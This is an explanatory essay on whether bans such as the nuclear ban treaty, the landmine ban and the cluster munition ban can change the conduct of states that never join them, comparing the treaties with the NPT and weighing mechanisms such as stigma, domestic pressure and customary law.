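# Whether a ban on a dangerous technology can work without the states that possess it

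## What do the two nuclear treaties require, and who stays outside them?

Nine states possess nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In January 2025 they held 12,241 warheads, about 90% of which were American or Russian, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Two worldwide treaties deal with these arsenals. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five of the nine possessors as "nuclear-weapon states", lets them keep their weapons for now and places every other member under inspection. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW, or ban treaty), which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, bans the weapons for all its members,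 but none of the nine possessors has joined it.

A treaty legally binds only the states that consent to it, so the ban treaty does not bind any country that has nuclear weapons. Its supporters still expect it to change how those countries behave. Whether they are right also matters for other dangerous technologies that a few countries lead in, including advanced artificial intelligence.

### The bargain in the NPT

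An NPT member's duties depend on whether it made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Article IX defines the five states that had done so as nuclear-weapon states, according to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the official text from the UN's disarmament office. India first exploded a device in 1974, Pakistan tested in 1998, and Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has weapons. These three could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states. They would then have to eliminate their arsenals and accept inspections of all their nuclear material, according to the *NPT tutorial* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Changing the date would require an amendment, and under Article VIII no amendment can pass without the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states.

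Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Article II bars non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving, making or acquiring nuclear weapons, and from seeking help in making them. Neither article stops the five nuclear-weapon states from building, improving or using their own weapons, or from threatening to use them. The rule on transfer also depends on who controls the weapons, and the United States has long kept bombs on the territory of European allies on the understanding that it retains control of them.

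Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept inspections, known as safeguards, under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The agreement must cover all such material (broadly, uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all the state's peaceful nuclear activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have no equivalent duty. But Article III also forbids every member, including those five, to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to "any non-nuclear-weapon State", including those outside the treaty, unless safeguards apply to the material. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the NPT, but they count as non-nuclear-weapon states under its 1967 definition, so the rule restricts what members may sell to them.

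In exchange, the non-nuclear-weapon states obtained two promises. Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. This is a generous concession, because plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Article VI commits every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It contains no timetable or figure for reductions, but Müller and Wunderlich (2020), in *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, call it the essential condition on which the other states agreed to renounce the bomb.

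Article X lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice, with its reasons. The article also set an initial term of 25 years for the treaty, which the members extended indefinitely in 1995. Only North Korea has invoked the right to withdraw. It joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, but the remaining members have never agreed on its status, and the UN disarmament office still lists its accession, according to Our World in Data's *Status of countries regarding the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Iran may become the second to do so. The Russian magazine Profile reported in *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* that Iran's parliament had declared itself ready to legislate for withdrawal in November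 2026, while its foreign ministry said that no decision had been taken and that Iran would keep its obligations as long as it remained a member.

### How frustration with one treaty produced another

NPT members meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. A final document needs unanimous approval, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026), so any member can block it. This method seemed to produce results on disarmament for a while, as the 1995 and 2000 conferences both agreed on lists of steps. But at the 2005 conference the United States, with support from Russia and France, declined to honour those agreements on the ground that another government had made them in different circumstances. Müller and Wunderlich treat this as the decisive break, arguing that nobody can build on an agreed step if a change of government can cancel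 it.

Campaigners drew the same conclusion at once. IPPNW, an international physicians' organisation opposed to nuclear war, proposed pursuing disarmament outside the NPT and copying the process that produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, in which like-minded states negotiated to a deadline and no state had a veto. In 2007 non-governmental groups formed a coalition around the idea, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). The campaigners also borrowed the landmine movement's way of talking, speaking less about national security and more about what a nuclear explosion does to people.

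In the final document of their 2010 conference, NPT members expressed deep concern about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, which gave supporters of a ban an opening. Three intergovernmental conferences on those consequences followed, in Oslo in March 2013, Nayarit in Mexico in February 2014 and Vienna in December 2014. At Nayarit, participants pointed to a "legal gap" because treaties banned biological weapons, chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, but not nuclear weapons, the most destructive of all. Austria offered a pledge to fill the gap, which 127 states endorsed, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*. Of the five nuclear-weapon states, only the United States and the United Kingdom attended any of the three conferences, and both attended only the one in Vienna.

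The 2015 NPT review then failed because the United States blocked the final document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). (The 2022 and 2026 reviews also failed.) Müller and Wunderlich report that the nuclear-weapon states had also blocked disarmament measures they had accepted five years before, and had refused to engage with the humanitarian argument. Governments that had hesitated to go ahead without the nuclear-armed states were now willing to do so.

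They moved to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. A working group met in Geneva in 2016 and recommended negotiations by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, and every vote against came from an ally of the United States, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW)*. That December the General Assembly approved the talks by 113 votes to 35. The negotiating conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. That vote was nearly unanimous in large part because states opposed to the treaty did not attend.

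Negotiating without the states that possess nuclear weapons limited what the treaty could contain. Some campaigners had wanted a full convention, like the one on chemical weapons, with detailed procedures for destroying stocks and checking that they were gone. To write one, the negotiators would have needed technical knowledge that only the possessors had. They settled for a simple prohibition and, under time pressure, chose the weaker option on several points. For instance, they did not ban the transit of nuclear weapons through members' territory or abolish the right to withdraw. Müller and Wunderlich report that this dismayed Switzerland and Sweden, both long-standing supporters of the humanitarian campaign.

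### What the ban treaty contains

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) lists what members undertake "never under any circumstances" to do. They may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, nor transfer or receive them. So far the list goes beyond the NPT mainly in applying to everyone. The larger additions come after that:

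- Members may not use nuclear weapons or threaten to use them. Nuclear deterrence consists in such a threat, so the clause rules out deterrence as a policy.
- Members may not assist, encourage or induce anyone, "in any way", to do something the treaty prohibits, and may not seek or receive such assistance themselves.
- Members may not allow anyone to station nuclear weapons on their territory.

These clauses create the most difficulty for umbrella states, which have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's for their defence. On a plain reading, a treaty member cannot ask an ally to threaten nuclear retaliation on its behalf. An umbrella state also cannot join with an exception for its alliance, because Article 16 rules out reservations.

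Article 3 requires states without nuclear weapons to keep the IAEA safeguards obligations they had when they joined. Any that lacks a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard type under the NPT, must conclude one within a fixed period.

Article 4 of the ban treaty gives a state with nuclear weapons two ways to join. It can disarm first, then cooperate with a "competent international authority" that verifies the irreversible end of its weapons programme. Or it can join while still armed, if it immediately takes its weapons off operational status, submits a plan for destroying them within 60 days, negotiates that plan with the authority, and finishes by a deadline that the members set. The treaty leaves members to designate the authority later. A country that hosts another state's weapons may also join before they are removed, provided it has them removed promptly. By either route,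 a former possessor must accept IAEA safeguards strong enough to give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material anywhere, which is more than Article 3 requires of other members. The NPT, by contrast, requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons.

Articles 6 and 7 address harm already done to people and land. Each member must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction affected by nuclear use or testing, and must take steps to clean up contaminated areas. Other members in a position to help must do so, and a member that has used or tested nuclear weapons has a responsibility to assist. None of the states that carried out the tests has joined, so the duty to care for victims and clean up the land falls first on countries such as Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where other powers tested their weapons.

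The ban treaty's closing clauses also differ from the NPT's. The NPT could not enter into force until the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and forty other states had ratified it. The ban treaty needed ratification by any fifty states, and reached that number in October 2020. Diplomats call such a clause a minimum participation rule. The NPT's rule reflected the view that the treaty was pointless without the leading possessors, while the ban treaty's rule ensured that no possessor could block or delay it. Withdrawal from the NPT takes three months. Withdrawal from the ban treaty takes twelve, and a member at war when that period ends remains bound until the war is over. Article 12 of the ban treaty obliges every member to urge outsiders to join.

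### Who has joined what

The ban treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories when its first review conference met in New York in late 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by the American television station WPXI in December. Another 46 countries attended as observers, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. Signatories that have not ratified the treaty have declared support for it but have not yet accepted its obligations, and observers have done neither. The treaty therefore binds 75 states, compared with the 122 that voted for it in 2017.

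The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* counts 190 members of the NPT, or 191 with North Korea. The parties to the ban treaty also belong to the NPT, except the Cook Islands and Niue, which consider themselves bound through New Zealand's membership. Among the umbrella states, Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* lists Japan, South Korea and Canada as opposed to the ban treaty and Australia as undecided.

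| States | NPT | Ban treaty (TPNW) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, United Kingdom, France, China | Members, as nuclear-weapon states | Outside |
| India, Israel, Pakistan | Outside | Outside |
| North Korea | Announced withdrawal in 2003; status disputed | Outside |
| Umbrella states such as Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | Members, as non-nuclear-weapon states | Outside |
| 75 parties to the ban treaty, among them Austria, Indonesia, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, South Africa | Members, as non-nuclear-weapon states (Cook Islands and Niue through New Zealand) | Members |
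| 26 signatories of the ban treaty | Members, as non-nuclear-weapon states | Signed, not yet ratified |
| South Sudan (has no nuclear weapons) | Outside | Supportive |

### Norms, verification and five meanings of "work"

Treaties can influence conduct by changing what states regard as acceptable, or by letting them find out what others are doing. The first works through norms, which Müller and Wunderlich define as shared understandings about appropriate behaviour. States may follow a norm because it suits them, because breaking it would harm them, or because they have come to think the prohibited conduct is wrong. But they may resent and defy a rule they see as unfairly made or unevenly applied, and both camps in the nuclear dispute make this complaint about the rule the other favours.

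When an inspector measures the plutonium in a store, neighbouring states learn whether any is missing, although the measurement doesn't make anyone want less of it. This kind of verification matters more for rules that a state could easily break in secret. A secret enrichment plant may run for years undetected, whereas a nuclear attack on a city would be obvious without inspectors.

A treaty may both set a norm and provide for verification, but not necessarily at the same pace. Article II of the NPT sets a norm against acquiring the bomb, and Article III provides for verification. Yet Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, describes the early NPT in Asterisk as "more signal than barrier". Controls became stronger after India's 1974 test, when exporting countries drew up a list of items they would sell only under safeguards. The ban treaty relies more heavily on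 the norm. NTI describes it as having no verification regime, while Müller and Wunderlich reply to critics that its members have the same inspection duties as under the NPT. Both descriptions are accurate, because the treaty has no inspectorate of its own and relies on the IAEA's. Specialists disagree about whether that would be enough.

As for whether a ban "works", people who argue about it often have different results in mind. There are at least five:

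1. Spread: does the ban stop more states from acquiring the technology?
2. Use: does it help to prevent anyone from using it?
3. Stocks: do existing arsenals shrink?
4. Outside policy: do non-parties change their doctrines, deployments, spending or other conduct, even while they keep the weapons?
5. Later entry: do possessors eventually join?

A treaty can do well on one of these and badly on another, and a good result does not prove that the treaty caused it. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but Robichaud attributes that to alliance guarantees, export controls, sanctions and the threat of force as well as to the non-proliferation norm. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record began 25 years before the NPT entered into force.

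The ban treaty can show little effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, because its members had already renounced them under the NPT, and it cannot directly reduce stockpiles while every warhead belongs to a non-party. Most of what it could add has to come from discouraging use, influencing the policies of states outside it, and bringing in possessors later. Possessors that joined the NPT late did so on different terms. France and China refused at first, then joined in 1992 and kept their warheads, while South Africa dismantled its six weapons and joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The ban treaty is open only to possessors willing to give up their weapons, as South Africa did.

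## How could a ban change the conduct of states that never signed it?

Supporters of the ban treaty expect it to work indirectly, through the reputation, voters, suppliers or legal position of governments that have not joined. Heather Williams, who directs a nuclear policy programme at a Washington think tank, describes their reasoning in *On Theories of Change* (2026). They expect campaigners to change how people think about nuclear weapons, and governments to write the new view into law. Public opinion and law would then together push nuclear-armed states towards disarmament.

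That sequence combines several ways of influencing an outsider. They depend on different conditions, so one can fail where another succeeds.

### Stigma

Sauer and Reveraert (2018), in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, ask whether possessing the bomb could become a stigma, which the sociologist Erving Goffman defined as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting". They draw on research on how societies treat minorities and the sick, which describes stigmatization as a series of steps. People pick out a difference and label it, attach a negative stereotype to the label, and separate "us" from "them". Those labelled then lose status and suffer discrimination. In the nuclear case, the non-nuclear majority would label the possessors, and a possessor that cared about its standing would have a reason to disarm.

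Campaigners and diplomats usually talk about stigmatising the weapons rather than the states that own them. Sauer and Reveraert argue that this makes little sense, because the purpose is to change what those states do.

In the sociological account, only people with power over others can stigmatize them. That looks like a serious obstacle when the targets include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Sauer and Reveraert respond with the philosopher Hannah Arendt's definition of power as the ability to act together. By that definition, 122 states voting for a treaty have power. But the definition does more to explain how these states can label the possessors than how the possessors would then lose status, which requires the majority to withhold something the possessors want.

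For a ban to change a state's conduct, that state must also share the standard by which others judge it. Sauer and Reveraert accept that the possessors don't yet share it and still treat their arsenals as a sign of rank. Boris Johnson, while mayor of London, wrote that scrapping Britain's nuclear missiles would visibly reduce the country's authority in the world. But the possessors joined the 2010 NPT statement of concern about humanitarian consequences, which gives campaigners some common ground with them.

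A government that others try to stigmatise has several ways to respond:

| Response | What the government does | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Conceals the attribute, or stays away when others discuss it | Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has weapons |
| Rejection | Denies that the stigma applies to it | The United States, Britain and France declared in July 2017 that they would never join the treaty |
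| Reversal | Presents the attribute as a virtue | Possessors credit the weapons with keeping the peace |
| Evasion | Blames someone else | India points to China and Pakistan, and Pakistan points to India |
| Acceptance | Agrees with the judgement and changes | South Africa gave up its weapons |

Only acceptance leads to disarmament, and some of the other responses can make matters worse. When a far-right party entered Austria's government in 2000, other European countries imposed symbolic sanctions. Many Austrians resented this as interference in a free election, and support for the European Union fell. Sauer and Reveraert acknowledge that nuclear-armed states might likewise become more determined to keep their weapons.

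The scheme is also so broad that almost any behaviour fits it. It classes the possessors' absence from the ban negotiations as avoidance, but a government may also skip talks because it thinks them pointless. Israel's silence about its arsenal fits too, though it began decades before the treaty. Acceptance would be much better evidence, and South Africa is the main case. Its last apartheid-era president, F.W. de Klerk, reportedly called disarmament part of the move "from a pariah state to an accepted member of the family of nations". But South Africa was a pariah mainly because of apartheid, and its security was improving as the Cold War ended and Cuban troops left Angola. The case shows that a government may give up the bomb to repair its reputation, but not that possessing the bomb had ruined that reputation.

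### Expectations that reach beyond the treaty's members

In a 2015 article on the landmine ban, which Sauer and Reveraert quote, Adam Bower of the University of St Andrews argued that treaties may create "social pressures toward compliance even among those states that reject their binding legal obligations". He reasoned that international law has a "nested structure", in which each treaty belongs to a larger legal and social order that includes states outside the treaty.

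One argument is that members of a nuclear ban can put pressure on states outside it by appealing to laws those states already accept. The United States has not joined the ban, but it accepts the laws of war, which forbid attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians or cause excessive harm to civilians. The ban's members declare that any use of nuclear weapons would break those laws. American officials can reply that the ban does not bind the United States, but they still have to explain how a nuclear strike could comply with the laws of war. That explanation may limit what military planners can propose.

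*On the Legality of Nuclear Deterrence* (Highsmith, 2019) cites American guidance that requires nuclear plans to respect the principles of distinction and proportionality and forbids deliberately targeting civilians. This is some evidence that the wider legal order influences American nuclear planning. But the United States adopted the guidance before the ban treaty existed, so it does not yet show that the treaty adds anything.

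This kind of pressure works only on a government that wants others to see it as law-abiding. Umbrella states may be more exposed to it than possessors. Matthew Harries, whom Sauer and Reveraert describe as a critical observer of the treaty, wrote that many umbrella states find outright rejection of it "politically uncomfortable", partly because they generally like to conform to international norms.

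Some existing nuclear rules also favour the possessors. The five nuclear-armed states that the NPT recognises can cite that treaty against the ban. NATO leaders did so at their 2021 Brussels summit, when they called the ban "at odds with the existing non-proliferation and disarmament architecture" (reproduced in National Institute for Public Policy, 2021). Considine, who has studied the ban treaty's effort to change how people talk about the bomb, concludes that its supporters would have to challenge nuclear governance institutions more strongly than they have been willing to. That would be awkward for the ban's members, which rely on the NPT to stop their neighbours from acquiring the bomb.

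### Pressure from inside open societies

People in a state that has not joined the treaty can use it to press their own government. Campaigners cite it in petitions, legislators cite it in motions, and a government that wants re-election may adjust its policy. Humanitarian language helps because many voters who would not follow a debate about missile numbers can follow one about burns and fallout.

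Public pressure brought the Netherlands, which hosts American nuclear bombs, into the negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but it did not change the country's defence policy. As Sauer and Reveraert recount, the peace organisation PAX collected 40,000 signatures against nuclear weapons, enough to oblige parliament to hold a debate. In April 2016 legislators argued for more than four hours and passed motions in favour of a ban, with votes from governing and opposition parties. That October, when a UN committee voted on whether to open negotiations, the Netherlands was the only NATO member to abstain. It was also the only one to attend the talks, where it cast the single vote against the treaty.

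In 2018, Sauer and Reveraert thought Britain was the nuclear-armed state most likely to come under serious pressure. Jeremy Corbyn, a lifelong anti-nuclear campaigner, then led the Labour opposition, and the Scottish National Party also opposed the British arsenal. Labour lost the 2019 election under Corbyn, and in 2021 the government raised its warhead ceiling to 260.

Campaigners can achieve less through the courts, because judges cannot enforce a treaty their country has not ratified, though they might consult it when interpreting the country's existing obligations.

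All of this depends on people being free to organise, publish and vote, which they are not in Russia, China or North Korea. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat and a leading advocate of the treaty, calls this imbalance "a natural function of democratic political systems" in a passage that Williams quotes. He compares it to human rights, where progress also tends to start in open societies. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2017) warn that the ban may divide democratic allies, weaken their ability to deter governments that care less about public opinion, and so make disarmament less likely. Kmentt's comparison explains why the pressure is uneven, but it does not address this risk, because giving up a deterrent might leave a country more exposed to a hostile neighbour in a way that a human rights reform usually does not.

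### Refusing to help

If members of the ban treaty keep to its clauses on hosting and assistance, a possessor that depends on foreign airfields, harbours, components or loans could find its arsenal more expensive or less useful. Unlike stigma, this could affect a government indifferent to its reputation. But it works only if the members control something the possessor needs and cannot easily get elsewhere.

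The members of the nuclear ban treaty currently control little that nuclear-armed states depend on. Sauer and Reveraert name Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey as the European countries that store American bombs, and none of the five has joined the treaty. Brad Roberts, a former senior American defence official, warned that the treaty would do "significant damage to the US nuclear umbrella" if US allies joined it. He meant this as a reason for them to stay out, but it also suggests that a few well-placed members could change a lot, though they would first need some other reason to join.

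The final text of the nuclear ban treaty also omits transit, so a member can let a nuclear-armed ship pass through its waters. *A Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, had listed transit among the things a ban might cover.

New Zealand tested this before the treaty existed, when its government turned away an American destroyer in 1985 because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States kept to its policy of silence, sent its ships elsewhere and, in response, suspended its security commitment to New Zealand in 1986. It removed tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships only in the early 1990s, after the Cold War. New Zealand kept nuclear weapons out of its own ports, but as a single small ally it could not change American policy.

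Finance may be easier to withhold, although the treaty doesn't mention it. Sauer and Reveraert argue that the ban on assistance may oblige banks in member states to stop investing in companies that build the weapons. Their examples come from Norway and Belgium, which haven't joined, so the institutions involved had no duty under the treaty. Norway's state pension fund excluded firms such as Lockheed Martin under its own ethical rules. The Belgian bank KBC cited the treaty when it decided in 2018 to drop such companies, apparently out of concern for its reputation. The effect on the arsenals is probably small, because governments pay for them out of taxes and large arms manufacturers can find other investors.

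### Could the ban become binding on everyone?

Customary international law, unlike a treaty, can bind states that have not signed anything. A customary rule forms when states generally follow a practice because they regard it as legally required. *New Hope for Nuclear Disarmament or Much Ado About Nothing* (2017), a legal assessment of the nuclear ban treaty, raises the possibility that a successful ban could bind states that never joined it by becoming customary law.

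The first difficulty is deciding whose practice counts. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held in 1969 that a new customary rule must reflect the practice of the states whose interests the rule specially affects. The British think tank Chatham House sees a strong argument that these include nuclear-armed states and their allies. They may also include states that lived through nuclear tests, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Brixey-Williams on the legal implications of the nuclear ban*. That would strengthen the position of countries such as the Marshall Islands, but it wouldn't exclude the nuclear-armed states. The same analysis concludes that for the ban to become customary law, all the nuclear-armed states and the vast majority of other states would probably have to follow it faithfully.

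Even if a customary rule formed, it would not bind a persistent objector, meaning a state that openly opposed the rule while it was developing. International law does not specify how often or in what form a state must object. Chatham House judges that NATO's repeated statements against the treaty appear to be an effective way of objecting. At the Brussels summit, for example, NATO leaders refused to accept "any argument" that the treaty contributes to customary law.

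The other possessors have a less consistent record of objecting. Sauer and Reveraert note that China, India and Pakistan abstained in the October 2016 committee vote and that North Korea voted in favour. A lawyer could argue that none of the four was objecting then. But China joined the other nuclear-weapon states in rejecting the treaty in 2018, and India has also declared that it does not accept the treaty as a source of custom. Both objected in time, because no rule has yet formed.

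Highsmith, who spent thirty years as a lawyer at the US State Department, makes the fullest argument against a customary ban. He starts from the ICJ's 1996 advisory opinion. The judges found no "comprehensive and universal prohibition" of the threat or use of nuclear weapons in treaties or custom, as quoted by the New Paradigms Forum, a website critical of the ban. They added that such threat or use would generally break the laws of war, but could not decide whether it would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake.

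Highsmith then argues that if deterrence were illegal, possession would in practice be indefensible too, because states have the weapons mainly to deter attack. But states have openly practised deterrence for decades, and customary law depends on what states do. He also denies that deterrence is a "threat" in the sense relevant to the laws of war, because it consists of many possible responses to many possible attacks. Nobody can assess whether a strike would be proportionate without knowing what the strike is.

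State practice is a very strong argument against a customary ban on possessing nuclear weapons. Nine states have them and dozens of allies rely on them, so it is hard to say that states generally treat possession as unlawful. Just Security's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and Its Limited Impact* also rejects a customary ban on use, but the existing laws of war already restrict use without any new custom. Highsmith himself writes that in most realistic scenarios a nuclear attack would have grave humanitarian consequences and might well fail the legal tests.

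Nuclear-armed states sometimes claim that the nuclear ban treaty can have no normative effect because they did not negotiate it and will not ratify it. A reply published by the American Society of International Law, *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, finds no support for that claim in basic legal analysis. A treaty can influence how lawyers and governments argue without binding those who reject it. *International Law and the Problem of Change*, which compares chemical and nuclear weapons, examines how law that rests on consent can change unless the most powerful states want it to. They did want a ban on chemical weapons. The United States and Russia, which had the largest stocks, both negotiated and joined the 1993 convention that banned them.

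### A rule that is ready when a government changes its mind

A ban may also influence a state later, after an election, a revolution or the end of a war has changed what its government wants. A leader who decides to disarm can then follow an agreed procedure and claim a recognised status, which can make the decision easier to defend at home. For this to work, the treaty must survive until the government changes its mind and must offer terms the government can accept, but it does not have to cause the change.

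The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, is the most encouraging precedent. Governments in the region, none of which had nuclear weapons, began work on it after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and opened it for signature in February 1967. The treaty was to take full effect only when every state in the region had joined and the outside powers had ratified two protocols. But a clause let each country waive those conditions and start at once, so willing states could go ahead and others could join later.

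Under Protocol I of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, outside countries agree to keep their territories in Latin America and the Caribbean free of nuclear weapons. Under Protocol II, the five nuclear-weapon states agree to respect the nuclear-free zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. Britain ratified Protocol II in 1969, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974, and the Soviet Union in 1979. Argentina, Brazil and Chile brought the treaty fully into force for themselves only in 1994, after Argentina and Brazil had ended military rule and their nuclear rivalry. Cuba ratified the treaty in 2002, completing the zone.

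All five nuclear-weapon states eventually made legal commitments under a ban written by states without the bomb. But they gave up little, since they kept all their warheads and accepted limits in a region where they had few plans to use them. Several also attached their own interpretations when they signed or ratified. The United States, for instance, maintained that the treaty did not affect transit.

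The ban treaty has no protocol of this kind, so a nuclear-armed state cannot begin with a smaller commitment than disarmament, such as a pledge not to attack members with nuclear weapons. Article 8 lets members consider additional protocols, but mentions them in connection with eliminating weapons programmes. Tlatelolco's record suggests that a protocol with more modest terms might attract signatures sooner, though some of the ban's supporters would see it as accepting the weapons they want to outlaw.

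### Does security come first?

Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and the fear of attack, doubt that a ban affects the main reason states have the bomb. They argue that a state disarms when it no longer needs the weapon, and that a treaty at most records the decision. Williams finds the same view among the nuclear-armed governments, which insist that security must improve before large reductions are possible.

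Considerable historical evidence supports the view that states give up weapons when they feel safer. Williams says the world's nuclear forces have shrunk by about 90%, mostly through agreements the great powers made when relations between them were good. She cites Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, who recalls that military planners reassessed the threat, then found room for cuts, and the arms treaties followed. Conversely, several European states have recently left the landmine convention because they feel less safe.

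Supporters of the ban reply that governments consider more than their security needs when they choose weapons. They also judge which weapons a respectable power may own and what owning them implies about a country. Sauer and Reveraert quote the scholar Anne Harrington, who writes that nuclear weapons "are powerful because we treat them as powerful". They also cite Scott Sagan's account of Charles de Gaulle, who wanted a French bomb partly as a symbol of independence. If prestige is one reason for having an arsenal, a treaty that reduces that prestige weakens the case for the arsenal even when the external threat stays the same.

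This reply is more convincing for some possessors than for others. Britain and France have American protection through NATO, and status visibly figures in their domestic debates. Pakistan built its bomb against a larger neighbour it had fought in several wars, and North Korea's leaders fear an attack by the United States. A loss of prestige seems unlikely to outweigh those fears.

The supporters' argument about legitimacy has decent evidence behind it for the use of nuclear weapons, but much less for their possession. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, whose work Sauer and Reveraert discuss, found that American leaders came to believe they should not actually use nuclear weapons but were still unwilling to give up deterrence. Highsmith, a critic of the ban, agrees that a taboo on use affects leaders' calculations, since those who break it could lose allies, prestige and money.

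The possessors' own approach also has a gap, as Williams acknowledges. It explains how very large arsenals shrink, but not how they reach zero. It also treats security conditions as outside governments' control, although governments help create them. A state that invades its neighbour, for example, adds to the danger it then cites as its reason for keeping nuclear weapons.

### What would count as failure?

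Herzog (2025), in *Dual-Track Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that the designers of the nuclear ban treaty chose a two-part strategy, to stigmatise the weapons now and to build institutions through which states could later disarm and verify disarmament. He therefore thinks critics apply the wrong test when they object that the treaty lacks verification, has removed no warheads and has no support from nuclear-armed states. In his view, such a treaty needs a longer time horizon than earlier nuclear agreements, though he leaves open whether it will end in disarmament.

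That is a reasonable point about a treaty that entered into force only in 2021. France and China took more than twenty years to join the NPT, and anyone who had judged its membership in 1975 would have missed them. But an argument for patience can excuse any result unless someone says in advance what should happen along the way. The mechanisms themselves suggest some tests:

- If stigma is growing, governments should find it harder to praise nuclear weapons or ask for them. Growing demand for the weapons, at no cost to a government's reputation, would count against it.
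- If domestic pressure works, at least one umbrella state should eventually join or send home the weapons it hosts. A long series of sympathetic governments that take office and do neither would suggest that alliances are stronger than campaigns.
- If withheld help matters, members should refuse requests that possessors care about. Members that quietly allow prohibited assistance would undermine it.
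- If the treaty is to serve a later change of mind, members must stay in and develop the verification that Article 4 leaves to them. A possessor that disarmed and ignored the treaty would show that it had prepared the wrong procedure.

Some early evidence on stigma is unfavourable. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in June 2025 that people now discuss tactical nuclear weapons as if their use "could be contained or permissible", which had once been taboo. Williams also cites a poll in which 76% of South Koreans favoured acquiring nuclear weapons, and a request by Poland's president that the United States move warheads to Poland. Supporters can fairly answer that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal would have had these effects with or without a ban. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare the policies of countries that face similar threats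 but where the treaty has received different amounts of attention.

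## Did the bans on landmines and cluster munitions change the states outside them?

Campaigners modelled the nuclear ban on two older treaties, whose effects have had longer to appear. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or near them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 prohibits bombs, shells and rockets that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these fail to go off and lie in fields for years, like mines. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out of both treaties, so their conduct gives some evidence of how a ban can affect states that don't join.

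### Two bans without the largest armies

In the mid-1990s governments discussed mines at UN talks in Geneva, where any of them could block an agreement. In May 1996 the talks produced restrictions on some mines but no ban. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty banning mines. The invitation surprised most delegates. Austria drafted the treaty. At the final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could settle a dispute, so no state had a veto.

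At Oslo, the United States would join the treaty only if it could keep mines in South Korea, delay its main obligations for nine years, keep the anti-personnel mines it packed with anti-tank mines, and withdraw during a war. The other delegations refused because they preferred a rule without exceptions to a weaker one that included the United States. On 3 and 4 December, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's newsletter article *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). It entered into force in March 1999, after forty ratifications.

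Norway used the same method for cluster munitions ten years later. Israel had fired large numbers of them into southern Lebanon in 2006, and states at the Geneva talks had again failed to agree on a ban. Negotiations among willing states began in Oslo in February 2007 and ended in May 2008 in Dublin, where 107 states adopted the convention.

The United States did not attend, but several of its allies did, and they wanted to be able to keep fighting beside American forces. The convention forbids members to assist anyone with a prohibited activity, and a background paper from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) notes that this matters for alliances between members and non-members. Article 21 therefore allows members to conduct joint operations with non-members that might use the weapon, but obliges them to discourage its use. The nuclear ban treaty has no such clause for umbrella states.

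Some substantial military powers, including Britain and France, joined both treaties. British and French forces had used cluster munitions in Iraq in 1991, and British forces used them there again in 2003. So these bans persuaded some countries to give up a weapon they had recently used, which the nuclear ban has not yet done.

### Bower's evidence on the outsiders

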